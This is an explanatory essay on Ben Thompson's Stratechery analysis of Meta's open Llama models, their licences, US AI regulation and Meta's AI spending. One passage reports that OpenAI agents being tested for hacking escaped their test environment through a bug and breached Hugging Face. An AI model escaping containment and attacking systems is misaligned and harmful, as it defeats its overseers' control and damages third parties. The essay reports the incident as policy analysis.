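# Ben Thompson's Stratechery on Meta's open Llama models and Mark Zuckerberg's AI spending

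## 2023–2024: Why Thompson thought Meta should give Llama away

Ben Thompson is a business analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the strategy of technology companies. Since 2023 he has followed how Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds its own AI models, from the Llama family to the Muse models of 2026. While OpenAI and Google kept their best language models on their own servers and charged for access, Meta let outsiders download Llama and run it on their own machines for free. Thompson thought this made good business sense. He argued that Meta gains when AI models are cheap and plentiful because it earns its money by selling advertisers access to people's attention.

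### Thompson, Stratechery and Aggregators

Thompson started Stratechery in 2013 and has worked on it full-time since 2014. *About* lists his earlier jobs at Apple (as an intern), Microsoft and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. He publishes one free article a week and three updates for subscribers, who paid $12 a month or $120 a year in 2021, according to Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery*. Subscriptions bring in the vast majority of his income, and his readers include technology executives and venture capitalists. He takes no money from companies for his opinions, owns no individual shares in the ones he writes about, and has turned down consulting and speaking work from them since 2016.

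Much of Thompson's writing on Meta rests on his theory of Aggregators, companies that win by controlling access to a very large number of users. Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators*, from 2017, sets three conditions. An Aggregator deals directly with its users. It pays almost nothing to serve each additional user, because its goods are digital. And suppliers come to it to reach those users, which attracts more users and makes each new one cheaper to acquire. These suppliers have to accept the Aggregator's terms, and they become interchangeable.

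Facebook fits the description closely. Its users post for free, professional creators follow the audience, and advertisers buy space through a self-service system. Thompson counted only Facebook and Google as "Super-Aggregators", companies with no marginal cost for users, suppliers or advertisers. Such a company wants as much supply as it can get, and Thompson based his view of Llama on this idea.

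### What Meta released, and on what terms

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and adapt it with further training. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, though the licence may restrict their use and the training data and code may stay private.

Meta offered the first Llama, in early 2023, only to researchers for non-commercial work, and someone with access leaked it. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 and was free for commercial use as well, with some conditions. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required a company to ask for a licence, which Meta could refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. A company that passed the limit later kept its rights. The agreement also barred anyone from using Llama 2 or its output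 to improve a different language model. A separate policy banned military uses, weapons development and the running of critical infrastructure, among other things.

The user limit affected only a few companies, but they were important ones. In Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023), the blogger John Gruber named Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as obvious examples. He also quoted a subscriber update in which Thompson identified Snap, with about 750 million users, as the company closest to the limit. Twitter fell below it. Fortune (2023) described the clause as ironic because Zuckerberg's announcement had praised open source for letting more developers build with new technology.

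Meta later loosened some licence terms. Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, compared the two licences line by line and found that Meta had dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other models. Developers who did so now had to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Meta kept the 700-million-user limit in the licences for both Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejected Meta's use of the label because of such terms. It pointed out in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. It made the same complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Thompson also called Llama open source, but added that "open weights" was perhaps more accurate.

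Zuckerberg explained the limit in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Meta wanted a share of the revenue if Microsoft or Amazon resold Llama through their cloud services, and was not trying to stop large companies from using it. Meta already had deals with nearly all the major providers, he said. The clause goes further than his explanation, since a company above the limit has no right to use Llama for anything until Meta agrees.

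### The May 2023 update

Thompson made the case for open models in a free Stratechery update in May 2023, two months before Llama 2 appeared. Meta had just released ImageBind, a research model that links text, images, sound, depth, heat and movement data. It was Meta's fourth AI release in a few months, and each had a different licence. Thompson thought the company saw an opportunity in openness but did not yet know how to take it.

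People in the industry were then discussing a leaked memo, supposedly from Google, whose author argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors, because free models were catching up quickly. Thompson thought this was overstated. He had seen from ChatGPT how much a model gains from reinforcement learning with human feedback, the stage of training in which people's ratings shape its answers. That stage is expensive, and open-source projects might not be able to match it.

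His larger objection was that a moat depends on what a company sells. A firm that sells cloud computing can win contracts by being slightly better than its rivals, but Meta has no cloud service. Zuckerberg had told investors that for this reason Meta was happy to share its infrastructure software and let the industry standardise on it, and Thompson applied the same reasoning to AI models. People use Meta's apps to post content and see what others have posted, so it doesn't matter to Meta who makes the content or with what tools. Thompson expected that if Meta gave away models that produce content, the output would appear mainly on its own apps. Meta should therefore want the world to have many good models, and it did not need to have the best one. It could also pay for the training and data that other open projects lacked.

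Thompson later described this update as a prediction of Llama 2. That slightly overstates it, because he never mentioned Llama 2 and wrote about what would follow if Meta opened its models. His suggestion for the licence was closer to what Meta did. Amazon would be able to host Meta's models and sell access to them, so he suggested terms like those of MongoDB, a database company whose licence keeps large cloud providers from taking its business. Meta's limit of 700 million users had a similar effect.

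Thompson expected Apple to gain more than anyone from open models, since it could run them on its own chips in people's phones, and he suspected that this was holding Zuckerberg back. He thought Meta should accept Apple's gain, because people would use those phones to make content for Facebook and Instagram. The Llama 2 licence required companies of Apple's size to get Meta's permission, so if Thompson was right about Apple, Meta was risking some of its own benefit.

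### "Meta and Open"

Thompson returned to the subject in April 2024 in *Meta and Open*. Meta had released Llama 3 the week before and had just announced that other manufacturers could license Horizon OS, the operating system of its Quest headsets. Thompson used the same account of Meta's business to explain both decisions.

Thompson began by arguing that Meta competes for time and attention. People use Facebook, TikTok and YouTube side by side, so the usage figures in one chart he reproduced add up to 372%. But their time is limited, and time on TikTok takes away from time on Instagram. Meta's competitors therefore include anything else that can fill a spare minute.

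Thompson then asked what Meta has that others lack. The company had long believed its advantage was each user's network of friends, but Thompson had doubted this since 2015. In 2016 Instagram copied Snapchat's Stories and halted Snapchat's growth, which strengthened the company's belief. TikTok then drew a huge audience with videos from strangers, and Instagram copied that too, with great success. Thompson concluded that Meta's real advantage is the amount of attention it attracts, and that how it first attracted that attention no longer matters much.

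Zuckerberg's own account of those years supports Thompson. He told Patel that Meta's apps had once ranked posts only from people and pages a user followed. When the apps began to recommend material from strangers, the number of candidates for each user grew from thousands to hundreds of millions.

Thompson argued that if Meta can hold people's attention with content from anywhere, it profits from whatever makes content cheaper to produce. He quoted his own update from the year before, which said that Meta's business already treats content as a commodity and that making its creation a commodity too "simply provides more grist for the mill". He thought Meta had to win outright in headsets and control the most devices, but that in AI it needed only a competitive model and would reach its goals "as long as a closed model doesn't win".

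The argument is weakest on who benefits. Thompson called Meta's apps the most obvious place for people to publish what they make with open models, but gave no evidence. TikTok and YouTube also depend on content that users publish, so Meta would pay the whole cost of training while every other feed shared the benefit. Extra content also doesn't give people more time to watch, so it helps Meta only when it suits someone better than what they would have watched anyway.

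Thompson's definition of the market also overlooks competition for people's attention, which is what Meta sells. A model that helps people make posts is useful to Meta, but someone who spends the evening talking to ChatGPT is not scrolling through Instagram. Zuckerberg seems to have worried about this more than Thompson did. He told Patel that if another company made good advances in reasoning and Meta had only a basic chatbot, Meta's product would be "lame" by comparison. He had concluded that Meta had to solve general intelligence and had raised its investment to match, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta does not need the best models.

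### The idea of a complement

Other writers have explained Llama with an older idea, which the programmer Joel Spolsky set out in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). A complement is a product that people usually buy with another one, as they buy petrol for a car. When a complement gets cheaper, demand for the main product rises. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", which means making them so cheap and interchangeable that the profit moves elsewhere.

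His best-known example is the personal computer. Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but deliberately kept the licence non-exclusive, so it could sell the same system to every company that cloned IBM's machine. Competition among the cloners pushed computer prices down, so more people bought computers, and each computer needed an operating system.

The blogger ben-mini, in *Commoditize Your Complements*, applies Spolsky's phrase to Llama. Rickard's *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?* works from a list of reasons for releasing software, which includes supporting a complement and reducing a competitor's moat. Thompson doesn't use Spolsky's phrase in the May 2023 update or in "Meta and Open". He writes of "making models into a commodity", and his reasoning is slightly different from Spolsky's. He treats models as tools for the people who supply Instagram with content, rather than as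 products people buy to go with Instagram. His argument that cheaper tools mean more supply again draws on his theory of Aggregators.

Spolsky also described how the strategy can go wrong. Sun Microsystems, which sold hardware, made software a commodity by funding free software. But it also made hardware a commodity by promoting Java, which let one program run on any machine. That left Sun with little it could charge extra for. Meta runs the same risk if people come to want the model more than the feed.

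### Open Compute and Android

Thompson called the Open Compute Project the best analogy for Llama. Google had transformed data centres in the 2000s by running its own software on cheap standard hardware. Facebook was too small in 2011 to copy this, so it published its designs for servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, and manufacturers built their supply chains around them. Volumes rose and prices fell, and Zuckerberg said Meta had saved billions of dollars.

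The analogy holds only in part. Facebook bought servers, so every other customer for the same design made Facebook's purchases cheaper, but Meta does not buy Llama from anybody. It can save money only if outsiders find better ways to run the model and tell Meta about them. Mitchell's text of the Llama 3.1 licence shows that developers own their modifications and have no duty to share them with Meta. Zuckerberg also told Patel that for some years companies with plenty of money could not get all the AI chips they wanted. When supply is that tight, giving Llama away may even raise what Meta pays for chips, because every new company running the model competes with Meta for them.

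Thompson's other analogy was Android, Google's free operating system for phones. He quoted the investor Bill Gurley, who wrote in 2011 that Google wanted to make any layer between itself and the consumer free, so that no rival could charge for access, and did not mean to profit from Android itself. By Thompson's figures, Google was paying Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on iPhones, about 30% of the world's smartphones, and in Apple's browser on other devices. That was about 40% of Google's spending on acquiring traffic, which implies a total near $50 billion and leaves $30 billion for all other phones, computers and browsers. If another company had owned the remaining 70% of phones and charged at Apple's rate, those phones alone would have cost Google about $47 billion a year. This estimate is crude, since iPhone users are probably worth more to advertisers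 than other people. Even so, Android looks cheap, since Thompson put Google's entire investment in it at $40 billion, less than one year of those payments.

Llama protects Meta less well than Android protects Google. In 2024 people opened Instagram without going through a language model, so no model's owner could charge Meta for access to them. Google also kept considerable control over Android phones and what came installed on them. Meta has very little control over Llama once someone has downloaded it, and cannot make developers send users or content to Meta.

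### Lower costs, independence and weaker rivals

Besides Thompson's own argument about the supply of content, he and Zuckerberg gave three reasons for releasing Llama, though they did not stress them all equally.

Thompson adopted Zuckerberg's argument that giving Llama away would lower Meta's costs. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, or a hundred billion or more, and that outsiders might help it do so 10% more efficiently. That would save $1 billion on $10 billion of spending, or $10 billion on $100 billion. Zuckerberg spoke of saving "billions or tens of billions", but saving tens of billions would take at least $200 billion of spending. The 10% was only an illustration, and applying it to all of Meta's AI spending is generous, because a cheaper way of running a finished model does not make the model cheaper to train. If half of the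 $100 billion went on running models, a 10% saving on that half would be $5 billion.

Patel asked whether Meta would still release a model that had cost $10 billion to develop. Meta would pay for the model anyway to run its own assistant, so the saving from releasing the weights should be compared with the money Meta could have charged for access, plus whatever help the release gives competitors. Zuckerberg thought that help was small as long as other companies had models of similar quality.

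Independence is also Zuckerberg's reason, and he spoke about it with more feeling. Apple and Google decide what Meta may offer on phones and take a share of the money, and Apple had several times blocked features that Meta wanted to launch. He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would gain the same power over AI. This is a reason for Meta to build its own model, but it could do that and keep the model private. To justify releasing the weights, Zuckerberg also had to argue that other developers wanted independence too, and that Meta would benefit from their improvements to a shared model.

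Zuckerberg repeated the argument about independence in July 2024, in an open letter called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", and added that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, does not rely on selling access to models. The letter accompanied Llama 3.1. Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model ecosystem* placed the largest version in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3, so Meta was by then giving away the kind of model that other companies sold.

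Thompson listed handicapping a closed competitor among the benefits of openness for Meta, a motive Zuckerberg did not mention to Patel. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported a blunter version from sceptics, who said Meta had come late to AI and wanted to blow the field open with a free and powerful model. This motive explains the release of the weights better than the wish for independence does, since a private model would take no customers away from OpenAI. It also explains why Meta would want Llama to be good enough to replace a paid model. But it depends on people choosing Llama over other free models. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that Llama's licence was becoming a liability, because developers could now turn to Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen. These alternatives were good news for a company that merely wanted the world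 to have many good models, but they also made Meta's own spending on free ones harder to justify.

### Strategy or philosophy

Thompson ended "Meta and Open" by noting that Meta uses "open" to mean different things. For headsets it means an operating system that other manufacturers can license, for data centres published specifications, for Llama open weights, and for programming tools such as PyTorch true open-source code. He thought Meta's reasons were strategic rather than philosophical, and Stratechery's *Meta*, his index of articles on the company, summarizes the piece with the words "This isn't desperation: it's smart strategy". In his view, Meta knows that its market is time and attention, and it will be open wherever openness makes its investment go further, improves the product or handicaps a competitor.

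Zuckerberg had told Patel a few days earlier that he was "philosophically" in favour of open source. He worried less about wide access to AI than about one untrustworthy company or government having an AI far stronger than everyone else's. On the practical question, however, he sounded much as Thompson described him. He had not promised to release everything, and would hold back a model if Meta could not release it responsibly. He would give away the $10 billion model "as long as it's helping us". He said many investors assumed that Meta would be open only until it made its models proprietary, and he thought they were missing how openness could create a lot of winners. But he acknowledged that if the model itself became more of the product, Meta would be "commoditizing" itself by giving it away, and the economics would be trickier. As far as he could tell in April 2024, Meta was not in that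 position.

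## 2023–2026: Thompson's case against restricting open models

Meta could keep giving Llama away only as long as governments allowed it. In autumn 2023, three months after Llama 2 came out, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Thompson criticized it sharply the same week in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*. He argued that nobody can foresee what people will do with a new technology, and that rules that hold back later entrants benefit the leading companies. He was still making versions of both arguments in 2026, when Donald Trump was president and the models were far more capable.

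### Gates, Jobs and the smartphone

Thompson's example was a 2007 conversation, four months after Apple announced the iPhone. The journalist Walt Mossberg asked Bill Gates and Steve Jobs what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates expected it to combine a phone with a camera, a wallet and navigation, but thought people would still want a bigger machine for homework or editing films. Jobs said he didn't know, since five years earlier he would not have guessed that phones would have maps. In 2012 people bought about 700 million smartphones, twice the number of PCs, and many buyers needed no other computer.

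Thompson thought the Biden administration was repeating Gates's mistake. In his view, it assumed that AI was dangerous, barely mentioned the benefits, and worried about AI teaching people things they could already learn from the internet, such as how to make bombs or carry out cyberattacks. He accepted that governments have a role in overseeing technology, but called regulation "a blunt instrument best applied after the invention, like an editor".

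The example is a better argument for humility than for leaving AI alone. If officials cannot foresee the uses of a technology, they cannot foresee its harms either, and neither can the people who build it. But the example does suggest why a regulator's wrong guess may do more harm than a company's. Gates misjudged the phone, and Apple was free to prove him wrong, which nobody could have done if the law had forbidden the product.

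### Who signed the extinction statement

Thompson also cited Gates, who in 2019 blamed the government's antitrust case for Microsoft's failure in phones. Thompson dismissed this because Microsoft had launched a mobile operating system eight years before the first Android device. He concluded that people should always examine the motives of those with something at stake.

He applied this to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, had published in May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The policy analyst Gregory Allen had told Thompson that it strongly affected Washington. Thompson counted the signatories by employer and compared the counts with each company's market position.

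| Company | Signatories | Position in late 2023, according to Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30, including Sam Altman | Ahead with consumers and developers |
| Anthropic | 15, including Dario Amodei | Second, with deals with Google and Amazon |
| Google | 81, including Demis Hassabis | Great products, but slow to ship them |
| Microsoft | 7, including Kevin Scott | Making money from AI without controlling its own models |
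| Apple and Amazon | None | Waiting for the market to come to them |
| Meta | 2 junior employees | Had its own models and was gradually opening them |

Thompson wrote that if regulation protects incumbents, it was notable that the early winners were raising the most alarm without stopping their own work. Meta surprised him most because it had its own models, yet nobody prominent there had signed. He attributed this to Meta's openness, which he saw as a bet that outsiders would invent things with its models and that its apps would capture the value. A company making that bet has little to gain from barriers to entry.

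Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, replied that the signatories had voiced these fears for years. Altman, for example, wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no lead to protect. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and Thompson's tally of company staff leaves out academics like Bengio.

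The tally also doesn't prove much, because Thompson read opposite motives into the same behavior. He thought OpenAI's staff called for caution because OpenAI was ahead, and Google's because Google was slow. He also didn't adjust for company size, though 30 people were a far larger share of OpenAI than 81 were of Google. A simpler explanation for Meta's absence is that Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, had publicly dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, and colleagues who agreed with him had no reason to sign. Meta also had an interest in open models, so Thompson's reasoning would cast doubt on its lack of concern too.

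### What the order required

Thompson described the order as setting "ultra-specific limits on model sizes and attributes", which a company could exceed if it was registered and approved. The order actually had no such limits and no system of approval. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report how they protected the weights from theft and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

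The main threshold was far above anything Meta had released. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Meta trained the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. That is less than 1% of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 a year later, still under half. Thompson had better reason to worry about what might follow, because the commerce department could change the threshold, and a reporting requirement can lead to a requirement to get permission.

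Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows whose article Thompson endorsed, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in his newsletter, Hardcore Software, meaning that an industry had bent regulation to its own benefit. But a training run above 10^26 operations would have cost something like $100 million in chip time, so the reporting duty applied to the richest companies rather than the start-ups that regulatory capture is supposed to hurt.

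On open weights, the order was more cautious than Thompson's article might suggest. It said that releasing weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation as well as substantial security risks, and asked the Commerce Department to study the question. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its review in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. The NTIA judged that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out permanently, so it advised officials to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

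Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months and never stopped Meta from releasing a model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, pointed out that once people can download a model's weights, nobody can withdraw all the copies. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix a weakness or cut off a user, but it can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to remove its safeguards, at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

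Open models are a problem for Thompson's idea of the regulator as an editor, because an editor can still change the text, while a government cannot take back a model already in circulation. A government that waits until the model has done harm can still punish the people who misused it and restrict the next release.

In 2023, Thompson argued against restricting open models because anyone with an internet connection could already cause the same harms. The NTIA review similarly considered "marginal risk", the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. The Llama models of 2023 probably didn't add much. But the result changes as models improve, so Thompson needed another argument by 2026.

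### DeepSeek and Kimi

Part of Thompson's argument rested on open models from Chinese companies. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A public summary on Stratechery described it as similar to OpenAI's o1, "except that it is actually open". Thompson then wrote a longer article, "DeepSeek FAQ", and Gruber (2025) quoted its point that o1 had been the only reasoning model on the market and the clearest sign of OpenAI's lead. Thompson wrote that R1 undid "the o1 mythology". Stratechery's *The World Discovers DeepSeek* recounts Wall Street's reaction that week to open Chinese models that rivalled those of the leading American companies.

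OpenAI had introduced o1 only four months earlier. It kept the weights private, but the model's ability did not stay scarce for long. An American ban on releasing weights would have applied to Meta but not to DeepSeek.

Thompson developed the point in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published on Stratechery on 20 July 2026. The Chinese start-up Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, an open model close to the best American ones. Thompson thought the American labs would be fine, though many people feared for them. Downloading a model saves the cost of research, but whoever runs it still pays for chips, and that bill grows with use. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's Sol, but it reportedly needed significantly more tokens to reach an answer. If it needed twice as many, the saving on output would disappear.

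He also expected AI for many tasks to become a commodity, in which case the companies with the lowest costs would earn the most. In his example, three suppliers can produce a unit for $10, $15 and $20. If demand requires all three, the price settles near $20, so the first earns about $10 a unit and the third earns almost nothing. Thompson believed OpenAI and Anthropic probably had some of the lowest costs for top-quality models.

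Thompson worried about American dependence on China for open models. He used Spolsky's phrase "commoditize your complements" to describe China's strategy, because China leads in robotics and manufacturing, and cheap AI makes robots more valuable.

Thompson blamed part of the dependence on the rules around distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Chinese labs distil the best American models whether or not the terms of service allow it. American makers of open models have to obey those terms, so they build on Chinese models instead and get the same knowledge second-hand. He proposed a law that would declare collecting training data fair use and stop AI companies from forbidding distillation, at least by other American companies. Such a law would have voided the clause in Meta's Llama 2 licence that barred people from using its output to improve other models.

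The proposal would probably help American open models, but writers and publishers whose work was used for training would get nothing in return. It would also make a closed model's abilities easier to copy into an open one that has no effective safeguards, which is the risk behind the safety objection.

Washington was then discussing limits on Chinese models. In *frontier models*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick describes an open letter that Nvidia organised against restricting open weights. OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, once people had noticed their absence. Anthropic, which had never released an open model, did not sign. This only partly fits Thompson's suspicion of the leading labs, since two of the three ended up defending their cheaper competitors. Nvidia also had an interest, because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

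### Cyber defence and the restrictions on Fable

The Trump administration went further than Biden's order. In June 2026 it restricted Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. Combs (2026) wrote in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* that the move surprised analysts and technology experts. The administration lifted its export controls about two weeks later, and Addington (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* that the public would get Fable 5 on 1 July. Thompson wrote later that month that government directives still effectively barred defenders from using Fable or Sol for cybersecurity.

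Thompson thought a recent break-in showed how dangerous this was. An autonomous AI agent had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for developers. Its security team first tried American models, but their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the team ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs. Thompson concluded that capable attacking models were already widely available, and that the only workable defence was to give defenders the best models too. He now answered the safety objection by arguing that a ban would deny defenders this ability while attackers still had it.

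The incident is good evidence that defenders need models they control. It is weaker evidence against the administration, because Hugging Face did not name the American models that had refused, and companies also set safeguards for their own reasons. A month later, Thompson (2026) explained in *Autonomy and Innovation* that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from their test environment through a bug while the company was testing their hacking skills. An open model had therefore helped to repair harm caused by a closed lab. But the agents also showed what a model with those skills can do without effective restraints, and no lab could switch off an equally capable model once its weights were released.

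Thompson applied only part of his 2023 standard to the 2026 restrictions. He was consistent on access, calling the administration's response to Fable "panicked" and "wrong-headed" and asking it to loosen the limits. He again blamed the labs, this time for "histrionics" that had pushed the government into a mistake. But regulatory capture explains the June restrictions poorly, because they hurt one of the leading labs. Adam Thierer, a critic of heavy regulation, wrote in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

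By 2026 Thompson had softened on the government's authority over AI. In 2023 he had called the Biden administration arrogant for claiming any role in directing AI. In July 2026 he allowed that it might make sense to reserve the strongest cyber abilities for the government and its allies if only one AI existed. In *AI*, his index of articles on the subject, he summarised an update from June by saying that the administration was "very likely wrong about Fable", but that this was "ultimately Anthropic's responsibility", an excuse he had not made for Biden's officials.

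In a separate dispute over military use of AI, Thompson argued that Anthropic should defer to a democratically elected government. The blog Birchtree objected that Congress had passed no law on the matter and that the government was simply using executive power. In 2023 Thompson had "fully" endorsed a passage in which Sinofsky told people alarmed about AI to go through the legislature and win their case democratically. By that standard, the government's demands on Anthropic needed a law as much as Biden's order did.

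Under Trump, the government came closer to the approval system that Thompson had wrongly seen in Biden's order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Slowing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slower AI development. In the public summary of his 14 September update, Thompson called the proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". The programmer Reece (2026) quoted the update's closing lines, in which Thompson rejected any national or global regime for regulating intelligence: "I'd rather roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out." Reece was not sure he agreed. Thompson had played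 down the dangers in 2023, but here he said he would accept even a serious risk for the sake of freedom. Evidence about open models can't settle whether freedom is worth that risk, and other people who would bear it may disagree with him.

A week later, in *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) gave a more careful account of the labs' motives than his count of signatories had. He now believed their concern for safety was genuine, but thought slowing down would also be useful to them. Models had improved so quickly that they had created several problems for the labs, which he called overhangs, and slower progress would give the labs time to reduce them. Hammond's objection does not refute this account, because a person can sincerely hold a belief for years and still profit from it.

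He had also become less sure that the labs could keep their customers. Six months earlier he had argued that profits would go to companies that combined a model with its harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Companies betting on interchangeable models, he thought, might struggle. Since then he had built a harness himself, with difficulty, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told him that Microsoft's harness would switch between models from several companies, including open ones. If other companies can do the same, open models have a better chance of replacing the labs' models.

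Others shared his suspicion, including Albergotti (2026) in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*. But supporters of a slowdown did not all want what Thompson feared. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quoted Dean Ball, who had signed an earlier letter on pacing. Ball said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one.

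Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also pointed to Anthropic's interests, since it was winning the race and preparing to go public. But he thought a race between a handful of unregulated companies was the worst arrangement, and he objected to Amodei's plan because he did not want the industry to police itself. Distrust of the labs therefore supports independent regulation as much as it supports no regulation. To reach his own conclusion, Thompson also has to assume that governments would do worse.

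## 2024–2025: The case for spending, the Zuckerberg interview and Llama 4

In April 2024, investors started asking when Meta would earn back the money it spent building models that it gave away. Zuckerberg asked shareholders for patience while Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI, as Oreskovic (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg warns of stock volatility as Meta bets billions more*. Meta raised its forecast for that year's capital spending, mainly on data centres and AI chips, from $30–37 billion to $35–40 billion. Its shares fell as much as 16% the next morning.

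Thompson had defended Meta through several earlier sell-offs, but this time he partly agreed with the sellers. By October he had changed his mind completely. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, which disappointed people. Thompson then had to consider whether AI threatened Meta more than he had thought.

### Doubts in the spring of 2024

In Stratechery's *Meta and Reasonable Doubt*, Thompson compared Meta with Microsoft and Google, whose shares rose that week although they were also spending heavily. Both rent computing power to other companies. Microsoft's cloud business had grown 31%, with AI services accounting for 7 percentage points of that growth. Meta has no cloud business, so nobody else pays to use its chips. Thompson had once seen this as a reason for Meta to give Llama away, but now it also made the company's spending harder to justify.

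He was also worried about advertising. Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ads it shows multiplied by their average price. When Meta finds a new place to put ads, supply jumps and prices grow more slowly or fall. Once that place is full, prices climb again. Instagram's main feed filled up in 2017, and Meta turned to Stories. When Stories filled up in 2020, it turned to Reels, its short videos. By 2024 Reels was filling up too.

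Thompson treats falling ad prices as a good sign, because they mean Meta has gained space to fill with ads and because rivals struggle to compete with cheap ads. In spring 2024 prices were rising, and he could not see where more ad space would come from. Zuckerberg hoped to make money from Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps, but had only vague ideas about ads and subscriptions for it. Thompson still thought Meta was a good long-term bet, provided that shareholders trusted Zuckerberg.

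### How AI was supposed to pay

Six months later, in Stratechery's *Meta’s AI Abundance*, Thompson wrote that he now felt "the exact opposite". He thought that no company was better placed than Meta to profit from generative AI, and that it could become the most valuable company in the world. He published the article the day before Meta's earnings and said the results would not change his view. He had decided that Meta AI had distracted him from the bigger opportunity in ads and the feed.

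His first example was generated advertising. Businesses already tell Meta what they want, such as purchases or app installs, and Meta finds the audience. They also supply several versions of an ad, which Meta tests on different groups before spending more on the best one. With generative AI, Meta could make an almost unlimited number of versions itself, measure whether each brought in more revenue, and use the results to target the next ad. Small businesses would gain most, since many can't easily produce good video.

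The test is less reliable than it sounds because Meta both sells the ads and estimates how well they work. Apple's privacy rules had cut off much of Meta's information about what people did after seeing an ad, so Meta had to estimate many of the resulting sales. Thompson acknowledged that advertisers cannot tell which ads failed, and that Meta profits from those ads too. He thought advertisers would accept this because Meta finds them customers they would otherwise miss.

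The second example was customer service. Some ads open a chat with the business. These ads are popular in Thailand and Vietnam, where companies can afford staff to answer. If AI agents could do that work cheaply, such ads might spread to richer countries.

Thompson's boldest forecast was that AI could let everything Meta showed people carry advertising. A generated picture in someone's feed might include a sweater Meta knows they would like, with a link to buy it. AI could also recognise products in ordinary photos and link to sellers. With so much ad space, he expected the price per ad to "approach $0 for basically forever", leaving competitors almost no way to undercut Meta.

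That would raise Meta's revenue only if the number of ads grew faster than their price fell. If the price halved, Meta would have to show more than twice as many. Since people's time is limited, most of the increase would have to come from more ads per minute, and too many could drive people away. Meta would also have to pay to generate posts, while users supply theirs for free. Thompson recognised this cost, but did not work out how very cheap ads would cover it.

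He also thought other companies might help pay for Llama. Training the largest models was becoming very expensive, so companies with less obvious uses for AI might license Llama instead of building their own. Meta would then be "subsidized" for models it needed anyway. This was the only part of his case in which sharing Llama brought in money directly, and it depended on the limits in Llama's licence, since nobody pays for a model they can use freely. The other parts, such as generated ads and customer-service agents, would work just as well with a private model.

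### The Llama API and the cost of chips

Thompson asked Zuckerberg about the economics in person on 28 April 2025, the day before LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers. Thompson had interviewed him twice before. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Mark Zuckerberg about the Metaverse*, from October 2021, AI hardly came up, but Zuckerberg said Meta would invest in virtual worlds "dramatically ahead of the business opportunity" and that not everything could be reduced to a business case at the start.

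A year later, in Stratechery's *An Interview With Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella*, Thompson asked whether Meta would lose its advantage if everyone had generative AI. Zuckerberg said this was not necessarily bad, because Meta needed its advantage to be in ranking posts and selling ads. Thompson gave much the same reason seven months later in his May 2023 update.

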